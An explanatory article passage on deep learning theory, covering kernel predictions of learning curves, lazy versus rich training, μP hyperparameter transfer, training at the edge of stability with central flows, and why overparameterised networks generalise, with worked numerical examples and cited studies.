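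These predictions use no measurements of trained networks. But the formula requires the modes, and for photographs the researchers had to compute them numerically from a large sample of the data, which gives little insight into why photographs have those modes. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) replaced that computation with another formula, whose inputs are the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the pixels vary together, and a breakdown of the target into polynomials.

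If the data vary independently along axes with variances γ₁, γ₂, …, and z₁, z₂, … are the coordinates along those axes rescaled to have variance 1, then the modes are approximately Hermite polynomials, such as z₁, z₂, z₁z₂ and (z₁² − 1)/√2. A mode's strength is the product of the original variances of the coordinates in it, counting repeats, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the mode's degree. For the Gaussian kernel e^(−|x−x′|²/2σ²), each extra degree multiplies this constant by 1/σ². If σ² = 5, γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.1, the strengths are proportional to 0.1 for z₁, 0.02 for z₂, 0.01 for (z₁² − 1)/√2 and 0.002 for z₁z₂. The kernel therefore needs fewer examples to learn straight-line trends along the main directions of variation than to learn how two directions interact.

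Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. Photographs are not Gaussian, but the formula still predicted well how test error varies with dataset size on CIFAR-5m, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and on SVHN, a set of house numbers. On ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, it predicted how many examples the kernel needed to learn particular polynomials, including the constant factors. Its predictions were less accurate on MNIST, and less accurate still on tables of numerical data, because these simpler datasets look less Gaussian. The formula also fails if the kernel is too narrow, and it applies only to kernels that are unaffected by rotating the data. This includes the kernels of fully connected networks but excludes those of convolutional networks, which use the arrangement of the pixels.

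### What the limit leaves out

These predictions work because training hardly changes the neurons, but this is also the theory's main defect. At infinite width, a hidden neuron responds to a photograph after training just as it did when its weights were random. The network does no *feature learning*, meaning its internal representation of the inputs doesn't adapt to the task.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) trained wide versions of two standard convolutional networks to recognise images from CIFAR-10, once in the usual way and once with settings that keep the linear approximation accurate. Those settings lowered test accuracy from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent for VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent for a ResNet. Two linear methods that learn no features had already reached 82.3 and 84.2 per cent.

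The lack of feature learning may not account for the whole gap. The linearised networks reached only 61 and 55 per cent accuracy on their training images, so gradient descent had not fitted the data. The researchers attribute this to badly conditioned equations, which make some modes so weak that training takes extremely long to learn them. They also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4 per cent. Even so, practical image networks seem unlikely to owe their success to the linearised regime if entering it makes them this much worse.

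### Lazy and rich training

Chizat and colleagues also showed that the linear approximation becomes accurate because of the scale of the model's output, rather than its width. For almost any model that starts with zero output, multiplying the output by a large number α means the weights have to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same targets, so the linear approximation becomes more accurate. They called this *lazy training*. Wide networks already contain such a multiplier, though it is easy to overlook. Their usual output is the sum over n neurons multiplied by 1/√n, which equals a plain average over neurons multiplied by α = √n, so the network becomes lazier as it gets wider.

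Theorists who wanted feature learning therefore changed the factor from 1/√n to 1/n. The output is then the average of the neurons' contributions, so changing it by 1 requires those contributions to change by about 1 each, however many neurons there are. (The learning rate must grow with n to allow this, because each slope is now smaller.) This is the *rich* regime. In the infinite limit, the output starts at zero and grows during training. We can still ignore individual neurons and follow their distribution, as with the molecules of a gas. However, K now changes during training, so the closed form no longer applies. The distribution instead follows a partial differential equation, which is generally much harder to solve.

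Chizat and colleagues showed both regimes in an experiment with two small networks. A *student* with 20 neurons learned from 15 examples whose targets came from a *teacher* with three ReLU neurons. The inputs were two-dimensional, so each neuron can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. When the student started with small weights, its arrows grew and turned to line up with the teacher's three, but they barely moved when it started with large weights, which have the same effect as a large α. The student fitted the training examples almost perfectly in both cases. Simon and colleagues reran the experiment with 200 neurons and changed only the multiplier α. The neurons clustered around the teacher's directions at α = 0.1 and stayed close to where they started at α = 30.

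Only the rich students found the structure behind the data, and this improved generalisation. With 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 neurons, the test loss rose with the starting scale until it levelled off at the value for the linearised model. In a further test, students with the 1/√n factor generalised poorly as they became wider, while the test loss of those with the 1/n factor stayed fairly close to zero.

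The kernel theory may still have some use outside the lazy regime. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the rich regime on polynomial targets and found that the networks learned the modes in the order given by the modes' predicted strengths. However, the training time was proportional to 1/√λ, not the 1/λ expected from a fixed kernel. They measured this exponent rather than deriving it, so this part of their work is characterisation. Simon and colleagues mention evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a trained language model for a particular purpose, takes place in a nearly linearised regime.

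### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Greg Yang and Edward Hu, among others, extended the rich limit to networks of any depth. Their recipe, the *maximal update parametrisation* or μP, specifies how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should depend on width. The aim is to keep the neurons' responses, and the changes in them at each training step, the same size at every width.

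The recipe is useful in practice because training a large model many times to find a good learning rate takes too much computation. Engineers would prefer to find the rate on a small model, but this is unreliable under the standard settings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained image classifiers of different widths and found that the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the smallest network gave very bad results on the largest.

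The problem appears even in a linear network with one hidden layer of width n, f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢx. Under the standard settings, the uᵢ start with typical size 1 and the vᵢ with typical size 1/√n. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term θx Σᵢuᵢ², which is about nθx. This is about 100θx at width 100 and 10,000θx at width 10,000, so a learning rate that suits the first network is far too large for the second. Under μP, the vᵢ start with typical size 1/n and have a learning rate of 1/n, while the uᵢ have a learning rate of n. The term is then about θx at any width, and so is the matching term from the change in the uᵢ.

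The table gives the general rules for width n. Adam is a widely used variant of gradient descent that divides each slope by its recent size, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate.

| Weights | Variance at the start | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | proportional to n | constant |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | constant | proportional to 1/n |
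| Output | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

In the Adam column, η is proportional to 1/n for hidden weights because a hidden neuron adds up n inputs. If all its weights change by η and push the sum the same way, the sum changes by about nη, and the 1/n factor cancels this growth. Input weights need no such correction because the data's dimension stays the same as the network widens. The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, also compares pairs of internal vectors by taking their dot product. For vectors with d entries, it should divide this product by d instead of the usual √d, because training tends to align the vectors and the terms of the product then no longer cancel as random numbers would.

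With these rules, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Yang and colleagues then tuned a model with 13 million weights, copied its settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, and beat the published results for BERT-large. The tuning took about as much compute as training the large model once. Using settings from a model with 40 million weights, they also beat the published results for the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, and this tuning took 7 per cent of the compute needed to train the large model. These results show that the settings were good, but not that they were the best possible, because a full search at that size would have taken too much compute.

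The theory predicts that the best learning rate will stay the same as a network gets wider, but it does not predict the rate itself. *μpscaling small models* (2026) notes that μP specifies how settings scale with width, not their absolute values at any given width. Researchers have to find those values by training small networks. The theory also does not cover every difference between a small model and a large one. Settings that combat overfitting, such as dropout, do not transfer, and Yang and colleagues had only experimental evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate chosen on a 12-layer network transferred well to wider networks but not to a much deeper one.

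### Does the infinite limit explain the transfer?

These rules can arguably be found without infinite networks. The linear example above shows how its two layers should scale, though it covers only one step of training. Engineers can also train models of several sizes, fit a curve to the best learning rates and extend it. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, observe that any rule found this way can be rewritten so that the best setting looks constant, as it does under μP. They also warn that a fitted curve may fail outside the range of the data, and that fitting it takes many training runs.

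The toy calculation is itself a small first-principles explanation, so the objection is more to the amount of theory required than to theory itself. μP did come out of the study of infinite networks, but this doesn't prove that the infinite limit is why it works.

Real training runs violate the assumptions behind μP. The derivation keeps the dataset and the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, but practical runs take a very large number of steps compared with the width, and larger models usually receive more data. The derivation also assumes that the weight updates line up fully with the signals passing through the network. Measured alignment is poor early in training and still incomplete at the end. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves learning rate transfer for linear networks, but no general proof exists for the networks used in practice.

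To find the cause, Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and their standard recipe, using transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Nearly all the benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, the table that gives each fragment of text its first vector. Their standard recipe reduces every learning rate in proportion to 1/n. Hidden layers need this reduction because they add up terms across the width, but the embedding layer doesn't because it only looks up a vector. With the reduction, the embedding layer learned too slowly in wide models, and training became unstable. Correcting this one rate made the standard recipe transfer about as well as μP, and slowing the embedding layer under μP brought the instability back.

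μP had prescribed the right embedding rate, so this is a success for the theory, but the other three changes contributed little. Researchers had conjectured that learning rates transfer mainly because μP preserves feature learning in the infinite limit. If one layer's learning rate accounts for most of the effect, successful transfer is weaker evidence than it first appeared that large language models behave like infinitely wide ones. There is more direct evidence in the close match between kernel predictions and networks only 20 neurons wide, but those networks were small and solved simple tasks. For the rich regime, Yang and colleagues found that wider networks did better throughout training under μP. This is what one would expect if they were approaching a common limit, but it does not show how close they were to it.

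## Training at the edge of stability

μP leaves the learning rate to trial and error, but optimisation theory has a rule for choosing it based on the curvature of the loss. The theorem behind the rule is correct, yet networks train well even when its main condition does not hold.

### The textbook guarantee

The one-weight model diverged when η went above 0.5 because of its *curvature*, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weight moves. Its slope rises by 4 for every unit of w, so the curvature is 4 everywhere. Curvature is also why the loss fell by less than the earlier estimate of η times the squared slope. If the slope is g and the curvature never exceeds C, the loss falls by at least

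η(1 − ηC/2)g²

With many weights, g² stands for the sum of the squared slopes. The guaranteed fall in the loss, η(1 − ηC/2)g², is positive whenever η is below 2/C, so a small enough step lowers the loss every time. Textbooks call this the descent lemma. In the one-weight model, C = 4, so the limit 2/C is 0.5, as before. With η = 0.1 and g = −8, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 64 = 5.12, which is exactly how much the loss fell in the first update.

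A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The *sharpness* is the largest of these curvatures at the current weights. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

The simplest curved loss is ½λx², with curvature λ. Its slope is λx, so each gradient descent update with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. Suppose η = 0.1 and x starts at 1. If λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, and x goes 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, switching sign at each step but shrinking toward 0. If λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, and x goes 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, passing 57 after ten steps. The threshold between the two behaviours is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. With many weights, curvature above 2/η in a single direction is enough to make a quadratic loss diverge.

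### What happens in real networks

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks throughout training. They used the whole dataset for every update, which removes the randomness of mini-batches. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. With a squared-error loss and a very small learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training, without reaching 600. They named this rise *progressive sharpening*.

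At η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, swinging further each time, as the quadratic example predicts. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

On a quadratic, training would have diverged at a sharpness above 200. In the network, the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 200, while the loss kept falling over the long run despite many short rises. The same thing happened at other learning rates, with the sharpness hovering around 2/η each time. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues called this regime the *edge of stability*. They found it in eleven architectures trained on the same photographs, in a transformer trained on text and in deep linear networks. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately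 started to climb again until training was back at the edge, so the step size had been limiting it.

A learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit would preserve the guarantee, but training can then take far more steps. When a VGG network was trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying within the guarantee would therefore require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16.

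The descent lemma is still true, but its condition fails at every practical learning rate for these networks, so it can't be used to predict whether the loss will fall or to explain why the networks train. It is also a poor guide to choosing the learning rate η. Setting η to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which conventional advice treats as ideal, did clearly worse than keeping it fixed at 1 divided by the starting sharpness.

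### How the oscillation holds the sharpness down

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked out why the swings do not grow forever. A toy loss with two weights is enough to show the mechanism:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 2y

The loss is shaped like a valley that runs in the y direction, with x measuring the distance from its floor. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley gets narrower as y grows. Its floor also gets lower as y grows, because of the −2y, so a weight that follows the floor downhill moves into narrower and narrower parts. This builds progressive sharpening in by hand. The updates are

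x ← (1 − ηy)x

y ← y + η(2 − ½x²)

With η = 0.1 the limit is y = 20. Suppose training reaches it with x = 0.5. At first x is small, so y keeps rising by nearly 0.2 per step. Because y is above 20, x changes sign and grows in size at every step. Once x is more than 2 away from the floor, ½x² exceeds 2 and y starts to fall, after peaking at about 22.2 at step 14. The swings keep growing until y drops below 20 at step 20, when x is about 5.1 from the floor, and then they shrink. By step 24, y has fallen to about 16.5 and the swings are small enough for y to start rising again.

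The second update depends on the square of x, so it is the same whichever side of the valley x is on. From either wall, the steepest way down points partly towards the floor and partly towards the wider end of the valley.

The same thing happens with any smooth loss. Let the weights be a distance x from a central point along the sharpest direction u, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient at the weights is then approximately

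∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

with ∇L, S and ∇S all taken at the central point. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second term produces the oscillation, and it averages out because x keeps changing sign. The third term always has the same sign, and ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. This term comes from the third-order part of the loss, one order beyond the quadratic approximation that optimisation theory normally uses. Damian and colleagues call the effect *self-stabilisation*.

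Gradient descent makes no lasting progress on the toy loss because the only way down leads into the narrow end. In a real network, it can lower the loss in many other directions without raising the sharpness. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their equations closely matched the loss and sharpness of two small image classifiers and a two-layer transformer. The simplified version of the equations has the same form as a predator–prey model whose cycles repeat forever, but in the networks the cycles settled into a steady oscillation after a few rounds.

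The proof covers a limited number of steps and assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is past the limit. In practice, several directions usually pass the limit, and their oscillations interact, often chaotically.

### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided the chaos by predicting only the average path. Averaging the three-term gradient over the swings removes the middle term and leaves a smooth equation, which they call the *central flow*:

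dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Here σ² is the average of x². Below the limit there are no swings, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness from rising any further:

σ² = 2(−∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖²

In the toy valley this gives σ² = 4, so the typical swing is 2, the size at which the two forces on y balance. If several directions are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it uniquely. The derivation relies on one experimental finding, that the sharpness stays at the limit, which self-stabilisation explains.

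The flow predicts a training run from the starting weights, the learning rate and the loss function with its data, using nothing from the run itself. Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared it with gradient descent on six architectures. A convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer classified part of CIFAR-10, while three sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) learned to sort. The predicted weights generally stayed close to the actual ones, whereas gradient flow took a different path once training reached the edge of stability. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and how strongly the weights swung in each direction. These predictions held for the vision transformer even when its weights swung in three directions at once, although the motion in each direction looked erratic. The evidence is mainly plotted curves, so the accuracy is hard to summarise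 in a single number.

The flow fails in fairly systematic ways. It becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises, and at very high rates real training sometimes explodes when the flow does not. It is less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, and its inventors cannot explain why. It often breaks down with ReLU neurons because the derivation assumes a smooth response and theirs has a corner. Computing the flow also takes much more computation than training, so all the tests used small networks. Its inventors expect it to hold for large networks because the edge of stability looks the same at larger scales, but this is an extrapolation.

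The central flow is useful even though calculating it takes more computation than running the experiment it predicts, because a smooth path is easier to reason about than a jagged one. The loss along the central flow never rises, so the short rises in the measured loss come from the swings and do not mean that training has lost ground. The equation also separates two effects of raising the learning rate: training moves faster, and the region of weights it can enter shrinks. This helps explain how training would have differed at another learning rate, which the descent lemma does not address.

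Several papers have tried to give the flow a firmer mathematical basis or restore the detail it averages away. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the flow as a formal limit of gradient descent when the loss has a very sharp valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) introduces a continuous model that reproduces the individual loss spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness. *Rod Flow* (2026) follows gradient descent itself and focuses on the calmer period after the first spikes.

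### Optimisers that adapt their steps

Cohen, Damian and colleagues extended the method to RMSProp. Like Adam, RMSProp divides each slope by its recent size, but it doesn't use momentum, a running average of past updates. People often describe this division as adapting to the loss, but it has been unclear what exactly it adapts to.

In a simplified version of the algorithm, all the weights share one step size. If the steps are too large, the weights swing and the slopes grow. The number that divides the learning rate grows with the slopes, so the steps shrink. The average step size therefore settles at 2/S, the largest that is stable at the current sharpness S, even though the algorithm never computes S. At a sharpness of 50, the average step size is 0.04, whatever learning rate the engineer has set.

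At the edge, the learning rate only controls how strongly the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, and no longer sets the step size directly. A higher learning rate often slows training at first, but it leads to regions where larger steps are stable, so training is faster in the long run. When the researchers removed this push from the equation, the flow moved into sharper regions, had to take smaller steps and ended up slower. Full RMSProp, which uses a separate step size for each weight, behaves similarly, though the flow predicts its path slightly less well. The method does not yet cover momentum, so it does not apply to Adam, which is more commonly used for large models.

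### Why the sharpness rises

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises to that value. The derivation doesn't use the internal structure of the loss, so it would work for any smooth function with the same tendency to sharpen. Anything specific to neural networks in this behaviour must therefore come from progressive sharpening, which still has no general explanation.

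The kernel theory of very wide networks can't explain why sharpness, the curvature of the loss, rises during training. In that theory the network's output is linear in its weights, so with a squared-error loss the curvature never changes. Consistent with this, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that wider networks sharpen less. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) adds that sharpening increases with depth, the amount of data and batch size. These findings describe how sharpening varies but don't explain why it happens.

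Small models partly explain training at the edge of stability. In the two-weight network f(x) = bax with x = 1 and a target of 3, the sharpness at a perfect fit is a² + b². If both weights start near zero and stay equal, the sharpness starts near 3, falls to 1.5 and then rises to 6. It rises because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are growing. In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) proved that gradient descent can converge at the edge for a broad class of losses that, like this one, depend on a product of two numbers.

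*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, with suitable starting weights, the sharpness of one very small classifier rises at every step until it passes 2/η. It rises through a different mechanism, in which training moves some examples closer to the boundary between the two classes, where the logistic loss curves most. Sharpening may therefore have no single cause.

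### Small batches and flat solutions

With the random mini-batches that engineers normally use, the sharpness doesn't always settle, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues could not predict its level from the settings. Larger steps and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness, so something similar to self-stabilisation probably happens. But the weights now move randomly as well as oscillating, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues doubt that there is always one smooth path for them to move around. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) makes some progress on the mini-batch case with equations for the average and spread of the weights, which contain the central flow as a limiting case and add corrections for batch noise.

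The push towards flatness also affects the finished network. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) points out that it affects some training examples more than others. If fitting an example more closely would raise the sharpness, the push works against doing so.

Many researchers suspect that flat solutions generalise better. Damian and colleagues cite earlier work in which lower sharpness and higher learning rates were both associated with better generalisation. In their own full-batch experiment, larger learning rates gave better results on new data. But changing the learning rate changes the whole path of training, so the experiment does not establish that flatness was the cause. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues state that they do not claim a link between flatness and generalisation.

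Sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalizes. In the two-weight network, the weights a = b = √3 have sharpness 6, while a = 30 and b = 0.1 have sharpness of about 900. Both pairs multiply to 3, so they define the same function and generalize equally well.

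## Why networks that can memorise anything still generalise

Size, like sharpness, doesn't determine how well a network generalises. Image classifiers often have dozens of weights for every training image and still generalise well, even though statisticians have traditionally expected a model with more weights than training examples to *overfit*, meaning it fits accidents of the training data that do not recur in new data.

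### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether such networks can memorise. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, so one frog might be labelled a truck and another a ship. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing the architecture, the learning rate or any other setting.

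A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, learned every label in a training set whose labels were random. It classified 9.78 per cent of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its whole training set, but it classified 85.75 per cent of new photographs correctly. Training took longer with random labels, but only by a small factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

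These runs used no regularisers, the techniques engineers add to discourage overfitting, yet the network trained on true labels still generalised well, with a test accuracy of 85.75 per cent. Adding two common regularisers, cropping the images at random and penalising large weights, raised this to 89.05 per cent.

The two CIFAR-10 runs differed only in the labels, so an explanation based only on what the network could represent cannot account for why one network generalised and the other did not. *Uniform stability*, which measures how much an algorithm's result can change when one training example changes, has the same problem because its standard definition also does not depend on the labels.

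### A classical bound with numbers

A *generalisation bound* is a guarantee that a model's true error, its error rate on new data, exceeds its training error by no more than some amount. For a single classifier that someone chose before seeing the data, the chance of a gap larger than ε on n random examples is at most e^(−2nε²). Training chooses the classifier after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover all M classifiers that it might have chosen. The chance that any of them has such a gap is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

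true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If each of Inception's weights takes 32 bits of storage, the network has 2^52,780,864 possible settings, so ln M is about 36.6 million. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 19.1. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network will get no more than 1,910 per cent of new photographs wrong. Such a bound is called *vacuous*, because we already knew that the error rate couldn't exceed 100 per cent. If each weight were stored in a single bit, the bound would still be 338 per cent.

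A guarantee that covers everything the network can represent, whatever the data, must also cover the random-label run, in which the training error was zero and the true error was 90 per cent. Even with a better way of counting, such a guarantee cannot limit the gap between the two errors to less than 90 percentage points.

### Overfitting that does little harm

According to textbooks, test error first falls as a model grows, because the model captures more of the real pattern, and then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a second fall, which begins once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. They called the whole curve *double descent*. The phenomenon is older than deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to at least 1989.

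Linear models are simple enough to show the cause. Suppose a model has d independent Gaussian features and fits n examples whose targets contain noise of variance σ². A standard calculation shows that fitting the noise adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the average squared test error when d is below n − 1, and σ²n/(d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1. For 100 examples this gives:

| Features | Error added by noise, in units of σ² |
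|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 features, only one set of weights fits 100 examples, and some of those weights must be very large to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 features, infinitely many sets fit. Gradient descent from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as it did when it found (1, 2) in the earlier two-weight model. Smaller weights cause smaller errors on new inputs.

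The table doesn't show that fitting the noise can also lose much of the real pattern. If all 1,000 features are equally strong, the smallest fit recovers only about a tenth of the pattern. Overfitting is harmless only when the pattern lies along a few strong features and many weak ones absorb the noise.

For example, suppose every input has one strong feature s, equal to 1 or −1, and a million weak features, which are random numbers with variance one millionth. The weak features of any two inputs are then almost perpendicular. The correct label is s, but 10 of the 100 training labels have the wrong sign. The smallest weights that fit all 100 labels give the strong feature a weight of 80/101, or about 0.79. For a mislabelled example, the weak features supply the −1.79s needed to reach the wrong label. For a new input, the weak features contribute only about 0.006, because they are almost perpendicular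 to those of the training examples. The output is therefore close to 0.79s, which has the right sign, so the model classifies new inputs correctly even though it has memorised ten wrong labels.

Peter Bartlett and colleagues found a similar split in a wider class of linear models, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A simple part of the fitted function predicts, while a spiky part memorises. This is a first-principles explanation, and it carries over to networks in the lazy regime, where the kernel formulas for test error also apply. Networks that learn their own features may also fit functions that split this way, but the linear calculation doesn't prove it.

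### Bounds from compression

The classical bound treats all settings of the weights alike. We can instead give each function h a probability P(h), chosen before seeing the data, and accept a weaker guarantee for improbable functions. The term ln M then becomes ln(1/P(h)). If every extra bit in a function's description halves its probability, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the compressed network's size in bits. The *PAC-Bayes* framework extends this idea to probability distributions over functions.

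A CIFAR-10 network that compresses to 10,000 bits would be guaranteed a gap of at most about 26 percentage points, down from 1,910. Compressing a network with 1.6 million weights that far is very hard, but researchers can come close by designing the training for compression. Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees, with 95 per cent probability, an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

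For language models, a bound is vacuous if it is no better than the loss from guessing every *token*, or fragment of text, at random. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained models by treating each document as one example. There are far fewer documents than weights, so they had to compress the models so much that the models wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token as an example instead, which gave them 1.2 trillion examples. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, with no compression beyond rounding the weights to a few bits each. The guarantee is narrower, however, because it covers new continuations of passages in the training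 data but not new passages.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give typical figures for a model trained on 20 tokens per weight. The training loss is about 2 nats per token (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), guessing gives 11, and the bound limits the gap between training loss and loss on new text to about 1.8. Other bounds are only just useful. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), GPT-2 Small has a measured loss of 7.37 bits and a bound of 14.84, while guessing gives 15.62. With a smaller sample of text, the bound rises to 20.11, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

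In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu, Alur and Kang applied the method to language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They trained a large-capacity teacher, then trained a student with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded those numbers. The student's guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of its measured accuracy in mathematics, programming and two other areas. The bound depends only on the student's score and compressed size, even though the teacher did most of the learning.

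That freedom is useful for proving bounds, but it also limits what they explain. Someone has to train the network, measure its loss and compress it before the formula gives a number. The result certifies that the network generalises, but a test set does this better, since 10,000 new photographs measure the error to within about 1.5 percentage points. The compression bounds also give a reason the network generalises, which is that it fits far more data than its description could hold by rote. But they don't explain why training found a compressible network. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can estimate from the training curve that a model contains little information, but can't explain why it contains so little.

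### Could any bound of this type work?

Most of these bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning that training error and true error are close for every function in some class at once. Researchers responded to the random-label experiment by shrinking the class to functions that gradient descent would plausibly reach. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that even bounds over this smaller class may fail to explain why networks generalise.

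In an experiment on handwritten digits, the test error of a five-layer network fell as m^(−0.43) as the number of training examples m increased, but two prominent generalisation bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. The bounds depend on how far the weights move from their starting values, and that distance increased with more data.

Their main argument uses a linear classifier. Each input combines a weak signal, which reveals its label y (1 or −1), with a long vector of random noise. After one pass of gradient descent, the signal contributes about 4y to the output on any input. The memorised noise contributes another 32y on a training example but almost nothing on a new input, so the classifier gets nearly all new inputs right. Reversing the noise in every training example while leaving the signal alone changes the outputs to 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all of these altered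 examples wrong.

Noise is equally likely to point either way, so the reversed dataset is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence requires every classifier in the class to have similar error on every typical dataset, but the trained classifier has nearly 0 error on new data and 100 per cent error on the reversed set. The guarantee is therefore nearly vacuous, even when the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with tiny test error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in experiments with a wide ReLU network that learned to separate two spheres, and proved that it also makes PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples.

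They note that their argument doesn't rule out bounds for training with explicit regularisation, or bounds that limit only how much worse the true error is than the training error, though they knew of no easy way to obtain the latter. The later success of compression bounds partly answers their argument. Nagarajan and Kolter had suggested that bounds on compressed networks work because compression deletes the memorised noise, in which case the bounds would not explain why the original network generalises. This worry is smaller for language models. In the typical case that Finzi and colleagues describe, rounding the weights raises the loss by only about 0.1 nats, so the compressed model is nearly the same as the original. Such models are also trained on many more tokens than they have weights, which leaves less room for memorising noise.

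### A preference for simple functions

Wilson thinks that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It can pass through any scatter of points, so it can memorise noise. But if the points lie on a line, it fits a line, because the penalty discourages higher terms. A model that can represent very many functions can therefore still generalise, provided that it is biased towards simple ones among those that fit. PAC-Bayes bounds take this bias into account. They are also consistent with the random-label experiment, because a network that has memorised noise doesn't compress well, so its bound becomes vacuous.

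The polynomial's preference comes from a penalty that Wilson added, whereas a network's must come from its architecture or its training. A single neuron shows how architecture alone can produce such a preference. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2^1,024 ways to label them. If the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten are negative, in which case the neuron outputs 0 for every combination. If all labellings were equally likely, the chance of getting this very simple one would be 1 in 2^1,024.

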